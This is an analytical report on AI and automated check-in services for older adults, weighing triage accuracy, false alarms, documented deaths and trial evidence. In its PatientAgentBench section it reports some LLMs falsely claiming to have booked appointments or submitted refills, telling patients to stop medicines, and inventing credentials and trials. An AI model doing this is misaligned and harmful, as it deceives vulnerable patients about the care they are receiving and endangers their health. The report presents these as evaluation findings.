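A confident all-clear from the transcript lowered the estimated chance that the patient was frustrated from 11.5% to 8.6%. For one-word turns, an all-clear added almost no information. The 24 calls contained 270 such turns, and the patient was frustrated in 18 of them (6.7%). Four of the five models caught only one of the 18 from the transcript, so the patient was still frustrated in about 6.3% of the one-word turns those models did not flag.

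Frustration is not the same as illness, however, since a healthy person can be irritated by a machine that repeats its questions, and someone who is retaining fluid can sound calm. The researchers also relied on listeners to identify frustration by ear, so the recordings were certain to contain some sign of it. Heart failure may not be audible, so the advantage of audio could be smaller for illness, though it could be larger for a symptom such as breathlessness. The study did not test either possibility.

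The failure on short replies probably does carry over. A reply of just "fine" gives a model no more evidence about pain or tiredness than about frustration. Frustrated patients may also answer tersely or hang up before they mention something important. In the Hippocratic AI study, about half of the patients did not stay until the end of the call.

Switching to audio does not easily solve the problem. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to listen to how the patient spoke, it caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, but it also raised 77 false alarms on the other 278, so only 23% of its flags were correct. With a neutral instruction, it caught only four. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught only four even when told to listen to the delivery. A service that relies on a model to judge tone of voice would therefore have to retest it after every upgrade.

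Michael and colleagues recommend that a service should not clear a short turn on the transcript alone, and should consider sending it to an audio model or a person. Sending every short reply to a person would be impractical when they make up more than half of all turns. A check-in service could instead select calls in which every reply was short, or short replies to questions that matter. It could also have the software ask something that "fine" does not answer, such as what the person ate for lunch. If the replies still reveal nothing, the service should tell the family or the care manager that the call was inconclusive. It should report "no concerns" only when the person said enough for the system to judge.

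It may also help to compare a person's replies with how they usually answer. Jeongeup's silent users normally give one-word replies, but one from an expressive user would be a change that someone could ask about. *From verbal fluency to naturalistic speech*, a review of research on language and loneliness in older adults, describes studies that used features such as pauses, pitch and length of response to distinguish lonelier or more isolated people from others, with 73% to 96% accuracy. The samples were small and the methods have had little testing on new groups of people, so the approach is promising but not yet a basis for deciding that someone is all right.

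### So she is well

Even a full and honest answer goes out of date. If a problem is equally likely to begin at any hour, it will start on average 12 hours before the next daily call, or three and a half days before the next weekly one. A daughter who reads Monday's reassuring report on Thursday is relying on three-day-old information. If the message gave the time of the last conversation, she could at least see how old the information was.

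The conclusion also covers much more than the questions did. A call about meals, sleep and mood gives the daughter almost no reason to believe that her mother's weight is stable.

### What a missed check-in means

The opposite error is to treat an unanswered call as a sign of danger. In Jeongeup, 11.2% of participants, about 335 people, never answered a call, although all participants had agreed to receive them. Together, these people missed at least 4,000 calls in three months. If staff had treated each missed call as a possible collapse, they would have repeatedly visited people whose behavior had not changed.

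People have many harmless reasons for not answering. They may be in the garden, out of the house or unable to hear the ring, and some are tired of the calls or distrust them. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes a focus group that researchers in the United Kingdom held about automated calls after eye surgery. One contributor said of calls from a machine speaking English, "I just put the phone down", and the group wanted a way to verify the caller because they were aware of scams. Depending on its rules, a check-in service might record such a hang-up as an answered call or a missed one, and neither record would show anything about the person's health.

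How worrying a missed call is depends mainly on how often the person normally misses one. Suppose that on any day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an emergency prevents someone from answering. One woman otherwise misses 2% of her calls, and her neighbour misses 40%. The chance that a missed call means an emergency is:

Emergency given a missed call = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × usual rate of missed calls)

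This comes to about 4.8%, or one in 21, for the woman who nearly always answers, and about 0.25%, or one in 400, for her neighbour. An unanswered call is about 19 times as alarming in the first case, yet a service with one rule for everyone treats both cases alike. Jang and colleagues describe Pyeongchang's waiting period as adjustable to the participant's preference, but the participant's record of answering would be a better starting point.

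A service should still follow up with people who never answer. Choi and colleagues found that they were more likely to live with others, which makes a missed call less worrying, but also more likely to have low incomes and difficulty with everyday activities. Some may have been unable to reach the phone before it stopped ringing. A service can learn little about such a person's day from one more missed call, but a run of missed calls from the start suggests that the phone is the wrong way to reach someone who may need more help than most. The sensible response is to visit once to find out why, then arrange a different kind of check-in if the person wants one.

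Other information can help distinguish absence from danger before anyone visits. *Seo-gu, Gwangju Prevents Lonely Deaths Using Call Records and Step Counts* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) describes a Korean district that uses data such as phone records and step counts to monitor 1,680 people living alone whom it considers at high risk of a solitary death. The system places an automated welfare call if someone has made and received no calls for a set period, so it doesn't disturb people who have recently been on the phone. If a second call also goes unanswered, staff from the local welfare centre intervene.

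This method can also raise false alarms and miss emergencies. Someone who seldom uses the phone will trigger a call whenever the period runs out, and a step count of zero may mean only that the phone is lying on a table. Someone who collapses just after a conversation will look active until the period ends. Phone records are most useful for explaining why someone has already gone silent, and even then they need to be recent. If the woman with heart failure missed Sunday's call, a chat with her sister on Saturday evening would be no reason to wait, because she normally answers every day and has been saying all week that she is tired.

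## Missed deterioration and false alarms

On the second Monday, the woman with heart failure weighs 68.8 kg, 2.8 kg more than a week earlier. If software marks that reading for review within 14 days, it has probably undertriaged her, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is. Undertriage delays help for someone who needs it. The opposite error is overtriage, such as an urgent rating for a healthy neighbour who wore a winter coat on the scales. Overtriage takes up a nurse's time and may frighten someone who is well.

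For a given system, reducing missed deterioration usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. With the weight rules, for example, a tighter limit catches more people who are retaining fluid but also flags more whose weight is only fluctuating, while a looser limit misses more people who are retaining fluid. No limit can separate the two groups, because the system uses only weight gain. Reducing both errors requires more information, such as the person's diagnosis or whether they are tired, or a better way of using the existing information.

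### Sentinel against simple rules

Kim and colleagues measured both missed deterioration and false alarms in their evaluation of Sentinel, published in March 2026. They took 500 readings from 340 patients, with a mean age of 70, over one 24-hour period: 228 of blood pressure, 195 of blood oxygen and 77 of weight.

Three doctors and three nurse practitioners rated the readings on Sentinel's four-level scale without seeing Sentinel's ratings. Three of the six assessed each reading, and the majority rating became the standard. The researchers left out 33 readings on which all three chose different levels. The majority considered 104 of the remaining 467 "actionable", meaning someone should contact the patient within a day. Of these, 24 were emergencies and 80 were urgent.

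The researchers also tested two simpler systems on the same readings: the fixed limits and the rule that compares each reading with the patient's 30-day average.

| | Sentinel | Fixed limits | Personal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable readings flagged (sensitivity) | 92 of 104 (88.5%) | 102 of 104 (98.1%) | 19 of 104 (18.3%) |
| Other readings left unflagged (specificity) | 311 of 363 (85.7%) | 215 of 363 (59.2%) | 341 of 363 (93.9%) |
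| False flags | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Share of flags that were right | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

The fixed limits missed fewer actionable readings than Sentinel, and the personal average raised fewer false flags. But Sentinel did much better than any simple compromise between the two. If a service applied the fixed limits to a random 24% of readings and the personal average to the rest, it would raise as many false flags as Sentinel but catch only about 37% of the actionable readings, compared with Sentinel's 88.5%. A well-tuned set of rules might do better than this mixture, but it would have to do far better to match Sentinel.

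### Sentinel against individual clinicians

Sentinel found 39 of 40 emergencies (97.5%), compared with 24 of 40 (60.0%) for individual clinicians. The researchers took each clinician in turn, kept only the readings on which the other two reviewers agreed, and checked whether the clinician and Sentinel each gave the same rating as that pair. For actionable readings in general, Sentinel matched the pair 90.9% of the time and the clinicians 69.5%.

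The 40 emergencies come from 24 readings, some of which were counted more than once. If all three reviewers rated a reading an emergency, it counts three times, once for each reviewer. If only two did, it counts once, as a miss for the third. Eight of the 24 must therefore have been unanimous and 16 split (8 × 3 + 16 = 40). This means that each of the clinicians' 16 misses was a case where two colleagues outvoted the third, who may sometimes have been right.

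Sentinel also used the emergency label more often, applying it to 56 of the 467 readings. The majority did not consider 33 of those 56 to be emergencies. A rater who labels more readings as emergencies will agree more often with any two raters who do the same, so part of Sentinel's advantage comes from caution rather than better judgment.

A clinician could miss an emergency in this comparison and still flag the patient for follow-up. One nurse practitioner matched the pair on only one of eight emergencies but caught 20 of 21 actionable readings (95%), presumably by rating many emergencies as urgent. Patients rated urgent would have had a call within 24 hours instead of 60 minutes. That 95% is higher than Sentinel's overall 90.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Sentinel outperformed every clinician on both measures.

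### Were the extra alarms justified?

On the four-level scale, Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the majority did and 38 lower. Two doctors reviewed the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels higher. Working separately, one doctor agreed with the original majority on two readings and the other on one. After discussing the cases, they agreed with it on none, and the paper reports that none of the escalations were overtriage.

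That figure is too favorable to Sentinel. In six of the 17 cases, the doctors' final verdict was "debatable", meaning the majority had rated the reading too low and Sentinel too high. Those six are still overtriage under the ordinary definition. The doctors could also see Sentinel's reasoning, and they did not review the other 88 readings, which Sentinel had rated one level higher than the majority had. Still, the review suggests that the majority had been too relaxed about some patients. It had rated nine of the 17 readings "not an issue", and neither doctor gave any of them that rating.

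Two LLMs, including the one that runs Sentinel, looked for patterns in all 105 cases. The most common pattern, found in 25 cases, was a large swing in blood pressure. Sentinel sometimes escalated a normal reading, such as 121/75, because earlier readings had varied so much. A nurse who rang that patient would find nothing to act on that day, though the swings might deserve attention at the next appointment.

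### What clinicians' votes cannot show

The test measured agreement with clinicians, who often disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same rating about 60% of the time, and all three reviewers agreed on only 214 of the 500 readings. When clinicians rated some readings again, they matched their own earlier rating 76% of the time on average. Sentinel was more consistent, giving the same answer on all five attempts for 83 of 100 readings, but this doesn't mean its answers were correct.

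The results also depend on how the clinicians' votes are counted. If one vote is enough to make a reading actionable, Sentinel's sensitivity falls to 80.0% and its specificity rises to 92.0%, even though its ratings are the same. Those rates imply that about 175 of the 500 readings were actionable and that Sentinel missed 35 of them, compared with the 12 it missed under the majority standard.

This retrospective test did not establish whether the patients who sent the 12 missed readings deteriorated, or whether calling patients about the 52 false flags would have prevented anything. If Sentinel and the clinicians missed the same early sign of illness, the test counted that as a success. The sample also did not include people who felt too unwell to take a reading.

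The comparison with clinicians is also weak because they worked from prepared summaries and typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on each reading. They might have done better, or worse, with a real patient in their care. AnsibleHealth, which makes Sentinel, funded the study, and all six clinicians were among its authors. The evaluation is good evidence that Sentinel sorts readings better than simple rules do, but it doesn't show whether Sentinel prevents harm. The researchers plan to study that.

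### When few people are ill

About 22% of the readings in the main comparison were actionable, because the patients had serious chronic illnesses. A daily check-in service for older people in general would encounter far fewer problems. Suppose it checks on 1,000 people a day, five of whom have an actionable problem, and its software has the same error rates as Sentinel:

- Problems found: 5 × 92/104 ≈ 4.4
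- People flagged wrongly: 995 × 52/363 ≈ 143
- Share of flags that are right: 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 143) ≈ 3%

In the study, 64% of flags were correct. Here the figure is 3%, although the software is no worse at telling people with a problem from those without one. With the fixed limits, the service would find 4.9 of the five problems on average, but would wrongly flag about 406 people. For half of its flags to be correct at Sentinel's sensitivity, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.4% of the people without a problem.

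Ranking the flags by urgency would be of limited help because Sentinel labelled 33 of the 443 non-emergency readings (7.4%) as emergencies. If one person in 1,000 had an emergency, the service would also have about 74 false emergencies a day, each with a 60-minute deadline.

These figures may be too pessimistic. A third of the study's non-actionable readings still needed review within 14 days, and readings from healthier people should be easier to clear. The number of false flags might therefore be well below 143. But it would have to fall to about four for half the flags to be real, so most would still be false. A service can't plan its staffing from a vendor's figures for a sicker population.

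### What false alarms do to responders

At five minutes each, the 147 or so flags would take about 12 hours of staff time a day. A responder who handled 20 of them in a shift would have a better than even chance of finding no real problem (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). This volume is plausible, since the average patient in Tele-HF, a heart failure trial that Kim and colleagues discuss, generated 35 alerts requiring contact over six months. That rate would come to about 190 alerts a day for 1,000 patients.

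People pay less attention to alerts that are usually wrong. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Doctors also became less responsive to computer prompts over a series of colonoscopies. Kim and colleagues cite studies of remote monitoring and decision support in which clinicians overrode 37.9% to 59.6% of alerts.

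A responder can be right to override an alert. When only 3% of alerts are correct, a responder who dismissed all of them would be right 97% of the time but would help none of the people who needed it. The override rate is therefore of little use unless someone also checks how often the dismissed alerts were real.

False alarms do harm when they lead responders to dismiss flags without checking them. Suppose responders ignore 40% of real and false flags alike. With a system that has 88.5% sensitivity, they would act on about 53% of problems (88.5% × 60%). A less sensitive system could do more good if it raised so few flags that staff investigated them all. With 70% sensitivity, for example, they would act on 70% of problems.

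The burden can also grow or move after a service starts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time and whose positive predictive value fell. They also note that triage software can reduce the alerts reaching doctors but shift the work to other people. In a check-in service, those people might be call-centre staff or a daughter who receives the notifications at work.

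### Invented facts and medication orders

An LLM that talks to patients can do harm in ways unrelated to its urgency ratings, such as inventing a clinical fact or telling someone to stop taking a medicine. In July 2026, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon tested ten models for such faults in *PatientAgentBench*. They ran each model through the same 1,200 conversations with simulated patients, who asked for things such as a prescription refill or help with a symptom. Each model could look up records, book appointments and request prescriptions in a simulated clinic.

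Two LLMs then scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six aspects, with an average of 3 counting as a pass. The table shows the pass rates for three of these aspects. "Workflow" covers whether the model carried out tasks correctly and reported them truthfully.

| Model | Clinical safety | Triage | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 86% | 97% |
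| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 60% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 36% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 47% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 46% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 32% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 32% | 58% |

The weakest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produced invented clinical information. This included false credentials for doctors, false pharmacy details and citations of clinical trials that don't exist. The Claude Opus and Sonnet models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were largely free of this fault.

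Direct medication orders were most pronounced in Qwen3-Next-80B, which told patients to pause metformin, a diabetes medicine, or to stop methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, without advising them to ask their doctor first. It also often claimed to have booked appointments or submitted refills when it had not. Qwen3-235B also made such false claims, but GPT-OSS-120B rarely did, despite its low scores elsewhere. In a check-in service, a false claim that a nurse will call could be worse than no offer of help, because the person may stop looking for other help.

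The strongest models also made mistakes. They rarely failed outright on safety, and when they did, it was almost always because they didn't give a suicidal patient a crisis hotline. Some Claude models repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on 2 July when the booking system had returned 3 July.

Triage was the weakest area for all ten models. They reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but when a patient with several illnesses made a routine request, they often processed it without asking how the patient was. Scores tended to be lowest with patients who were terse, sceptical or stoic (calm and inclined to play down symptoms), and the woman who is "fine, just tired" resembles these patients. GPT-5.5's average triage score varied by 0.79 points depending on the patient's personality, more than any other model's.

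The top of the ranking should be read with some caution because the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the judges. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is probably too large to be explained by favouritism. Clinicians who scored a sample of 75 conversations were more lenient than the judges on safety, by almost a full point on average, so the pass rates may be too low. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, and a check-in agent whose main job is to ask about symptoms should ask more questions than these general assistants did.

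Better instructions may close much of the gap. When Vatanparvar and colleagues wrote clinical screening and safety principles into the software around a model, it passed nearly 99% of conversations on every aspect. They had based those principles on the benchmark's findings, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new cases.

A reader may also catch an unsafe output before it causes harm. In 16 Kenyan clinics that Sebin and Karaman Sebin discuss, reviewers found that an LLM had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these appeared in the final documentation. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failure after 14 days did not differ significantly, and investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the LLM. An older person who hears advice directly from a check-in agent has no clinician to discard bad recommendations, as the Kenyan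 patients did.

### Documented harm

The best-documented deaths in this area involve emergency alarms and human operators rather than automated check-ins, but a check-in service can fail at the same points.

*Mr YZ* (Godfrey, 2025), an English coroner's report, describes a 64-year-old man with Huntington's disease, which can affect speech, insight and the response to pain. He had a severe open ankle fracture when he pulled his emergency cord at 2.20 one morning. His first words were unintelligible, and when the operator asked questions, he indicated that he was OK and did not need help. The operator logged the call as accidental, and the man bled to death before 8 a.m.

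The operator had followed the protocol. Godfrey found that the operator might have learned the key information by giving him more time, asking him to repeat his first words, or asking different questions. Software that followed the same protocol would probably have made the same mistake. A safer rule would treat an unintelligible reply as a reason to investigate even if a clear "I'm OK" follows, particularly when the person has a condition that affects insight.

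An operator can also receive an alarm and send the wrong kind of help. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Caroline and Bernard Cleall Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2025) describes a case in which an operator sent the telecare service's own responders to a house. They called the fire brigade only after they arrived and found a fire, too late to save the two occupants. The fire service wanted telecare packages to include a smoke detector by default, because the operator would have known from its signal what kind of help to send.

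Equipment failures can go unnoticed for longer. Anoush Summers's wrist alarm was reported broken on 6 January 2024, but nobody repaired or replaced it, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Anoush Summers Prevention of future deaths report* (2024). She fell at home on 11 January, after 4.45 p.m. She was still wearing the alarm when a carer found her at 9 the next morning, and she died of hypothermia two days later. The coroner concluded that the lack of a working alarm had probably contributed to her death. A check-in call that evening might have revealed the fall, because she would have been unable to answer.

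Check-ins also depend on working equipment, and one fault can affect many people at once. In December 2025 the British communications regulator Ofcom fined Virgin Media over its transfer of telecare customers from analogue to digital landlines. BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* reports that the company's approach left thousands of people with devices that were not connected to a monitoring centre. Neither Ofcom nor the company gave an exact number. When an alarm is silent, a monitoring centre can't tell whether its owner is well or the line is dead, so a service needs regular test signals. If it makes automated calls, it needs a separate alert for when the calls stop going out.

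Some reports provide much weaker evidence. Ålandstidningen's *Larmade hemtjänsten* (2026) reports that someone receiving home care in the Swedish region of Östergötland was found dead after pressing their alarm, but that alone doesn't show that a faster response would have saved them. *10명 중 1명 공적 지원받았는데도 ‘지키진 못했다’* (구, 2026) reports that in about one in ten of a group of isolated deaths in South Korea, the person had received public support. Authorities direct support to people at high risk, so some deaths among them are likely even if the support works.

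Official reports about medical AI don't show how common harm is either. Of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. Nobody knows how many people used those devices without incident, or how many incidents went unreported.

Undertriage is especially likely to be missing from such reports because the system's record, like the log entry for the man with Huntington's disease, will show nothing wrong. To find such cases, a check-in service would have to compare its unflagged contacts with later deaths and emergency admissions.

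## Whether check-ins make older adults safer or healthier

Check-ins might benefit older adults in four ways. Someone who collapses may get help sooner, early treatment may prevent hospital stays or deaths, regular contact may improve mood, and people may simply feel safer. One benefit does not guarantee another. A person can feel safer without being safer, and someone who gets help after six hours instead of thirty may still die. The main studies measured different things:

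| Service | People and design | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| OKEachDay | 30 people, 8 weeks, randomized | Mood and health questionnaires, interviews about feeling safe |
| Pyeongchang programme | 100 people, 6 months, no control group | Caregiver burden, mood, quality of life |
| CareCall for people with dementia | 80 people, 31 weeks, no control group | Depression, memory, attention, language |
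| Tele-Help/Tele-Check | 18,600 people, 11 years, compared with the general population | Suicides |
| Tele-HF (heart failure) | 1,653 people, 6 months, randomized | Hospital readmissions and deaths |

None of these outcomes is getting help sooner, although that is why many check-in services exist.

### Getting help sooner

The case for this benefit rests on reasoning and individual rescues. A daily service limits the delay to about a day plus the time responders take. How much that helps depends on who else would have noticed. With a daily service, someone would have found the woman in Belton who lay dead for two months much sooner. The service would make almost no difference to a person whose carer visits every morning.

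Emergencies are also too rare for a small study to measure the benefit. Jang and colleagues recorded no genuine emergencies among 100 people in Pyeongchang in six months, or about 50 person-years. That is compatible with any rate up to about 6 emergencies per 100 people per year (3 ÷ 50, by the rule of three). If the true rate were 3 per 100, there would be, on average, only 15 emergencies per group in a one-year trial with 500 people in each group, and researchers would have to establish when each one began. A service could start by recording the time between a person's last confirmed contact and the arrival of help.

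### Feeling safe

Reassurance was the main benefit people described in interviews about OKEachDay, the English service with a daily OK button. One participant called it "a comfort blanket". On a scale from 1 to 10, users gave it an average of 7.7 for helping them live independently and 9.5 for ease of use. The participants were probably more favourable to the service than most users, because only 52 of the 295 people Fothergill and colleagues approached expressed interest in the study.

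Not everyone found the routine reassuring. One participant was relieved when the trial ended because remembering the button "did tie me down". Another withdrew because they worried about falling when they stood up to press it. A third left the button unpressed every day so that someone would phone, which suggests they valued the staff more than the device.

Feeling safe has value in itself, but it can also be dangerous. Before the Tele-HF trial, Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010, *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*) identified one main risk, that patients might put off urgent care because they believed their answers would alert a clinician immediately. The researchers told patients to contact their clinicians directly about anything urgent, and they reported no adverse events. A check-in service could give the same warning, particularly if nobody reads its flags at night.

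### Mood and loneliness

Fothergill and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive OKEachDay immediately or after an eight-week wait. Thirty people completed the study, 13 with the service and 17 on the waiting list. They described the effects as small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, based on comparing the OKEachDay group with itself eight weeks earlier. Some of the changes were for the worse, including the largest, a decline in mental health of 0.33 standard deviations.

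| Average change over eight weeks | OKEachDay | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health (higher is better) | +3.05 | −1.87 |
| Mental health (higher is better) | −3.34 | −3.15 |
| Mental well-being (higher is better) | +1.54 | −1.00 |
| Anxiety and depression (lower is better) | +0.07 | +0.58 |
| Loneliness (lower is better) | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Quality of life (higher is better) | −1.38 | −1.59 |

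Loneliness rose by the same amount in both groups. The biggest difference in favour of OKEachDay was 4.9 points for physical health, but the groups were so small that a rough 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to more than 10. The OKEachDay group was also considerably lonelier at the start, and two people on the waiting list received the service by mistake.

This was a feasibility trial, meant to find out whether a larger one could work, so it is no criticism that it settled nothing. The suggested size of the larger trial, 150 people, does look too small. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups' final scores, researchers would need about 390 people in each:

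2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

Taking people's starting scores into account would reduce that number, but probably not to 75 per group.

Two Korean studies found clearer improvements but had no control group. In Pyeongchang, average depression scores fell from 5.7 to 4.0 on a 27-point scale over six months, and anxiety scores fell from 3.0 to 2.2 on a 21-point scale. One quality-of-life measure improved slightly and another barely changed. The programme included home visits to install the equipment and assessments by nurses, either of which might have improved people's mood. The participants were also relatively willing, since 250 of the 556 people the researchers considered had refused to take part.

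The Pyeongchang study's main outcome was caregiver burden, which fell from 17.1 to 16.2 on an 88-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. Scores up to 20 count as little or no burden, so there was little room for improvement. Caregivers became less likely to feel that they were the only person providing support (P = .003), but this was one of 22 questionnaire items, and a strict correction for testing that many would require a P value below about .0023, which this result misses.

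In the other study, Kang and colleagues followed 80 people with dementia, whose average age was 80, who received CareCall twice a week. After 31 weeks, the median depression score fell from 8.5 to 6.0 on a 15-point scale, and the median memory score rose from 3 to 4 out of 10. Attention and language scores did not change significantly overall, but attention scores fell among men.

Of the 34 people who began with symptoms of major depression, 15 moved into a milder category. Some of them would probably have done so without the calls, because people who score badly on one day tend to score closer to their average the next time. That is a weaker explanation for the whole group's improvement, since the researchers had not selected people for depression. But other support, changes in medication or the attention participants received could have contributed, and repeating a memory test can itself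 raise the score. The CareCall and Pyeongchang studies each had at least one author employed by the company that supplied the technology (Naver Cloud and SK Telecom, respectively).

A randomized trial at Seoul National University should provide better evidence. Its entry in the ISRCTN clinical trial registry, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), lists 400 participants from four welfare centres, above the target of 294. For 12 weeks, one group received two calls a week from an LLM that asked about topics such as meals, sleep, mood and medication. Because both groups kept their usual home visits and phone calls from care staff, the trial tests whether AI calls add anything to human care, not whether they could replace it.

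The trial mainly measures loneliness, along with well-being, depression, frailty, perceived safety and the care workers' workload. It was due to finish on 31 March 2026. ISRCTN lists no results, and the researchers intend to publish by 31 March 2027. The registry describes the trial as double-blind, but participants must know whether they are getting the calls, which could influence how they rate their own loneliness. The listed outcomes do not include hospital stays or the time taken to get help, so even a good result would not show whether the calls improve either.

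Trials of similar technology provide little evidence about whether it reduces loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 review that also covers robots, combined three randomized trials with 190 people in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations compared with the control groups, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23. That range includes both an enormous benefit and serious harm. Results also varied so much between trials that the average means little.

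### Suicide and regular calls

The most striking result for any check-in service comes from Tele-Help/Tele-Check, the Italian programme in which paid staff rang people twice a week. Sakashita and Oyama report the number of suicides over 11 years, alongside the number expected from rates in the general population:

| | Suicides | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | 11.98 |
| Men | 4 | 8.88 |

If the women had died by suicide at the expected rate, the probability of two or fewer deaths would have been about 1 in 1,900. For men, the probability of four or fewer deaths was about 6%, so their result could more easily be due to chance. Only 16% of users were men, which made an effect on them harder to detect.

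The result in women is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but selection could plausibly explain it. People who accepted a referral and agreed to regular calls may have been at lower risk than those who refused. But the programme was aimed at isolated people with disabilities, who might be at higher risk than average. Without random assignment, nobody can tell which influence was stronger.

People who used the service for at least six months also had fewer hospital admissions, fewer requests for home visits from doctors and fewer depressive symptoms. These figures exclude people who stopped earlier, some of whom may have stopped because their health was getting worse. Users could also call staff whenever they wanted, and Sakashita and Oyama suggest that the relationship with staff made people more willing to use their emergency alarms. An automated service that called just as often might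 not build that relationship.

### Heart failure trials

Researchers have tested home monitoring for heart failure much more thoroughly than welfare calls. The Tele-HF trial is especially relevant because it used what was essentially an automated check-in, although patients placed the call. Every day, they phoned a computer system and used the keypad to answer questions about their symptoms and weight. The system flagged certain answers.

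The trial ran at 33 American cardiology practices from 2006 to 2009 and enrolled people who had recently been in hospital with heart failure. Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored patients and 51.5% of those receiving usual care had returned to hospital or died. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.0 percentage points fewer with monitoring to 5.6 more, which makes a large benefit unlikely. Death rates were almost identical, at 11.1% with monitoring and 11.4% with usual care. The median age was 61, but monitoring didn't help patients aged 65 or over either.

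Many patients did not keep up the calls. Of those assigned to monitoring, 14% never used the system. Among those who made at least one call, the proportion calling at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% in the last. Chaudhry and colleagues considered this a best case for adherence, because they had supplied telephones and scales and staff followed up with people who stopped calling.

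Kim and colleagues describe two later trials with contrasting results. BEAT-HF combined monitoring with health coaching and did not reduce readmissions over 180 days. TIM-HF2 had doctors on duty day and night who could change patients' medicines, and it reduced deaths by 30% (95% confidence interval 4% to 50%). It also cut the days patients spent in unplanned hospital stays by 20%. The benefit disappeared within a year of the service ending.

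The wider evidence is just as mixed. *Effects of Different Telemonitoring Strategies on Chronic Heart Failure Care*, a 2020 meta-analysis, found that monitoring reduced deaths by an average of 15% across 21 trials and hospital admissions by 10% across 25. Its statistical checks also suggested bias, possibly because small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a 2025 review of 32 trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and no clear effect on overall readmissions or quality of life.

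Even similar systems have had different results. *Clinical Effects of Home Telemonitoring in the Context of Diabetes, Asthma* describes an American trial in which 280 patients either received usual care or weighed themselves and answered yes/no questions twice a day. After six months, 11 of the 138 monitored patients had died, compared with 26 of the 142 who received usual care. This result is more favorable than Tele-HF's, but Tele-HF was almost six times as large, and the smaller trial found no significant difference in the time before patients first returned to hospital or died.

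### The extra deaths in Tele-ERA

Tele-ERA, a trial in four primary care clinics in Minnesota, enrolled 205 people at high risk of returning to hospital. Their average age was 80, closer to that of the users of most check-in services. Half received home equipment that included scales, a blood pressure cuff and a device for measuring blood oxygen (American College of Physicians, *Telemonitoring was associated with greater mortality and did not reduce hospitalizations*, 2012). Over a year, 63.7% of the monitored group and 57.3% of the usual-care group went to hospital or an emergency department, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

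In the monitored group, 15 of 102 people died (14.7%), compared with 4 of 103 in the other group (3.9%). If monitoring had made no difference, a gap that large would arise in fewer than 1 in 100 trials (P = .008).

The extra deaths do not establish that monitoring killed anyone. With only 19 deaths, a small imbalance in how ill people were at the start could have a large effect on the result. If three of the deaths in the monitored group had occurred in the usual-care group, the count would have been 12 against 7, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Nine monitored patients also entered hospice care, compared with four in the usual-care group, which may mean the monitored patients were sicker. However, Fox News' *telemonitoring not as effective in keeping older patients out of hospital* reports that the groups had similar numbers of recent hospital stays when the trial began, and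 that the researchers could not explain the extra deaths.

Monitoring could also have falsely reassured patients, leading them to wait at home because they thought someone was watching their readings. The monitored group did not go to hospital less often, but the totals can't show whether they went too late.

Other small trials in similar patients were more encouraging. *Impact of telemonitoring home care patients with heart failure* tested monitoring in older people receiving care at home. In that trial, 43% of the monitored patients, only nine people, went a year without a hospital admission, compared with 14% of the control group. These trials are not enough evidence to tell an 80-year-old that home monitoring will prolong her life. Tele-ERA is a good reason for a service to track deaths among its users.

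### Whether the response made the difference

Kim and colleagues blame the failures partly on what happened after a reading arrived. They say Tele-HF overwhelmed clinicians with alerts and had no set procedure for responding to them, whereas TIM-HF2 succeeded because doctors were always available to act. This explanation is attractive because an alert helps no one until someone acts on it. They also cite a meta-analysis in which mortality was lowest when staff intervened within a day of a change in the patient's readings.

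One trial offers further support because it separated human contact from home readings. *What is the impact of systems of care for heart failure* reports that 45% of patients in usual care died within 12 months, compared with 29% of those whose readings went to a central service and 27% of those a nurse phoned regularly. The automatic readings appear to have added little benefit beyond that of a nurse's calls.

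But Tele-HF is a poor example of flags going unanswered. Its protocol required staff to contact every patient who triggered a flag and to record what they did. If they recorded nothing, the coordinating centre followed up. Chaudhry and colleagues say that cardiologists made deliberate decisions about the flags, such as changing medicines, advising on diet and referring patients for appointments. The practices were chosen partly for their enthusiasm.

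Tele-HF's staff reviewed patients' answers only on weekdays, so a flag raised on Saturday waited until Monday, whereas a doctor in a service like TIM-HF2's could have changed the patient's medicines that day. The delay may have kept some patients from getting early treatment, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because staff did review answers on most days.

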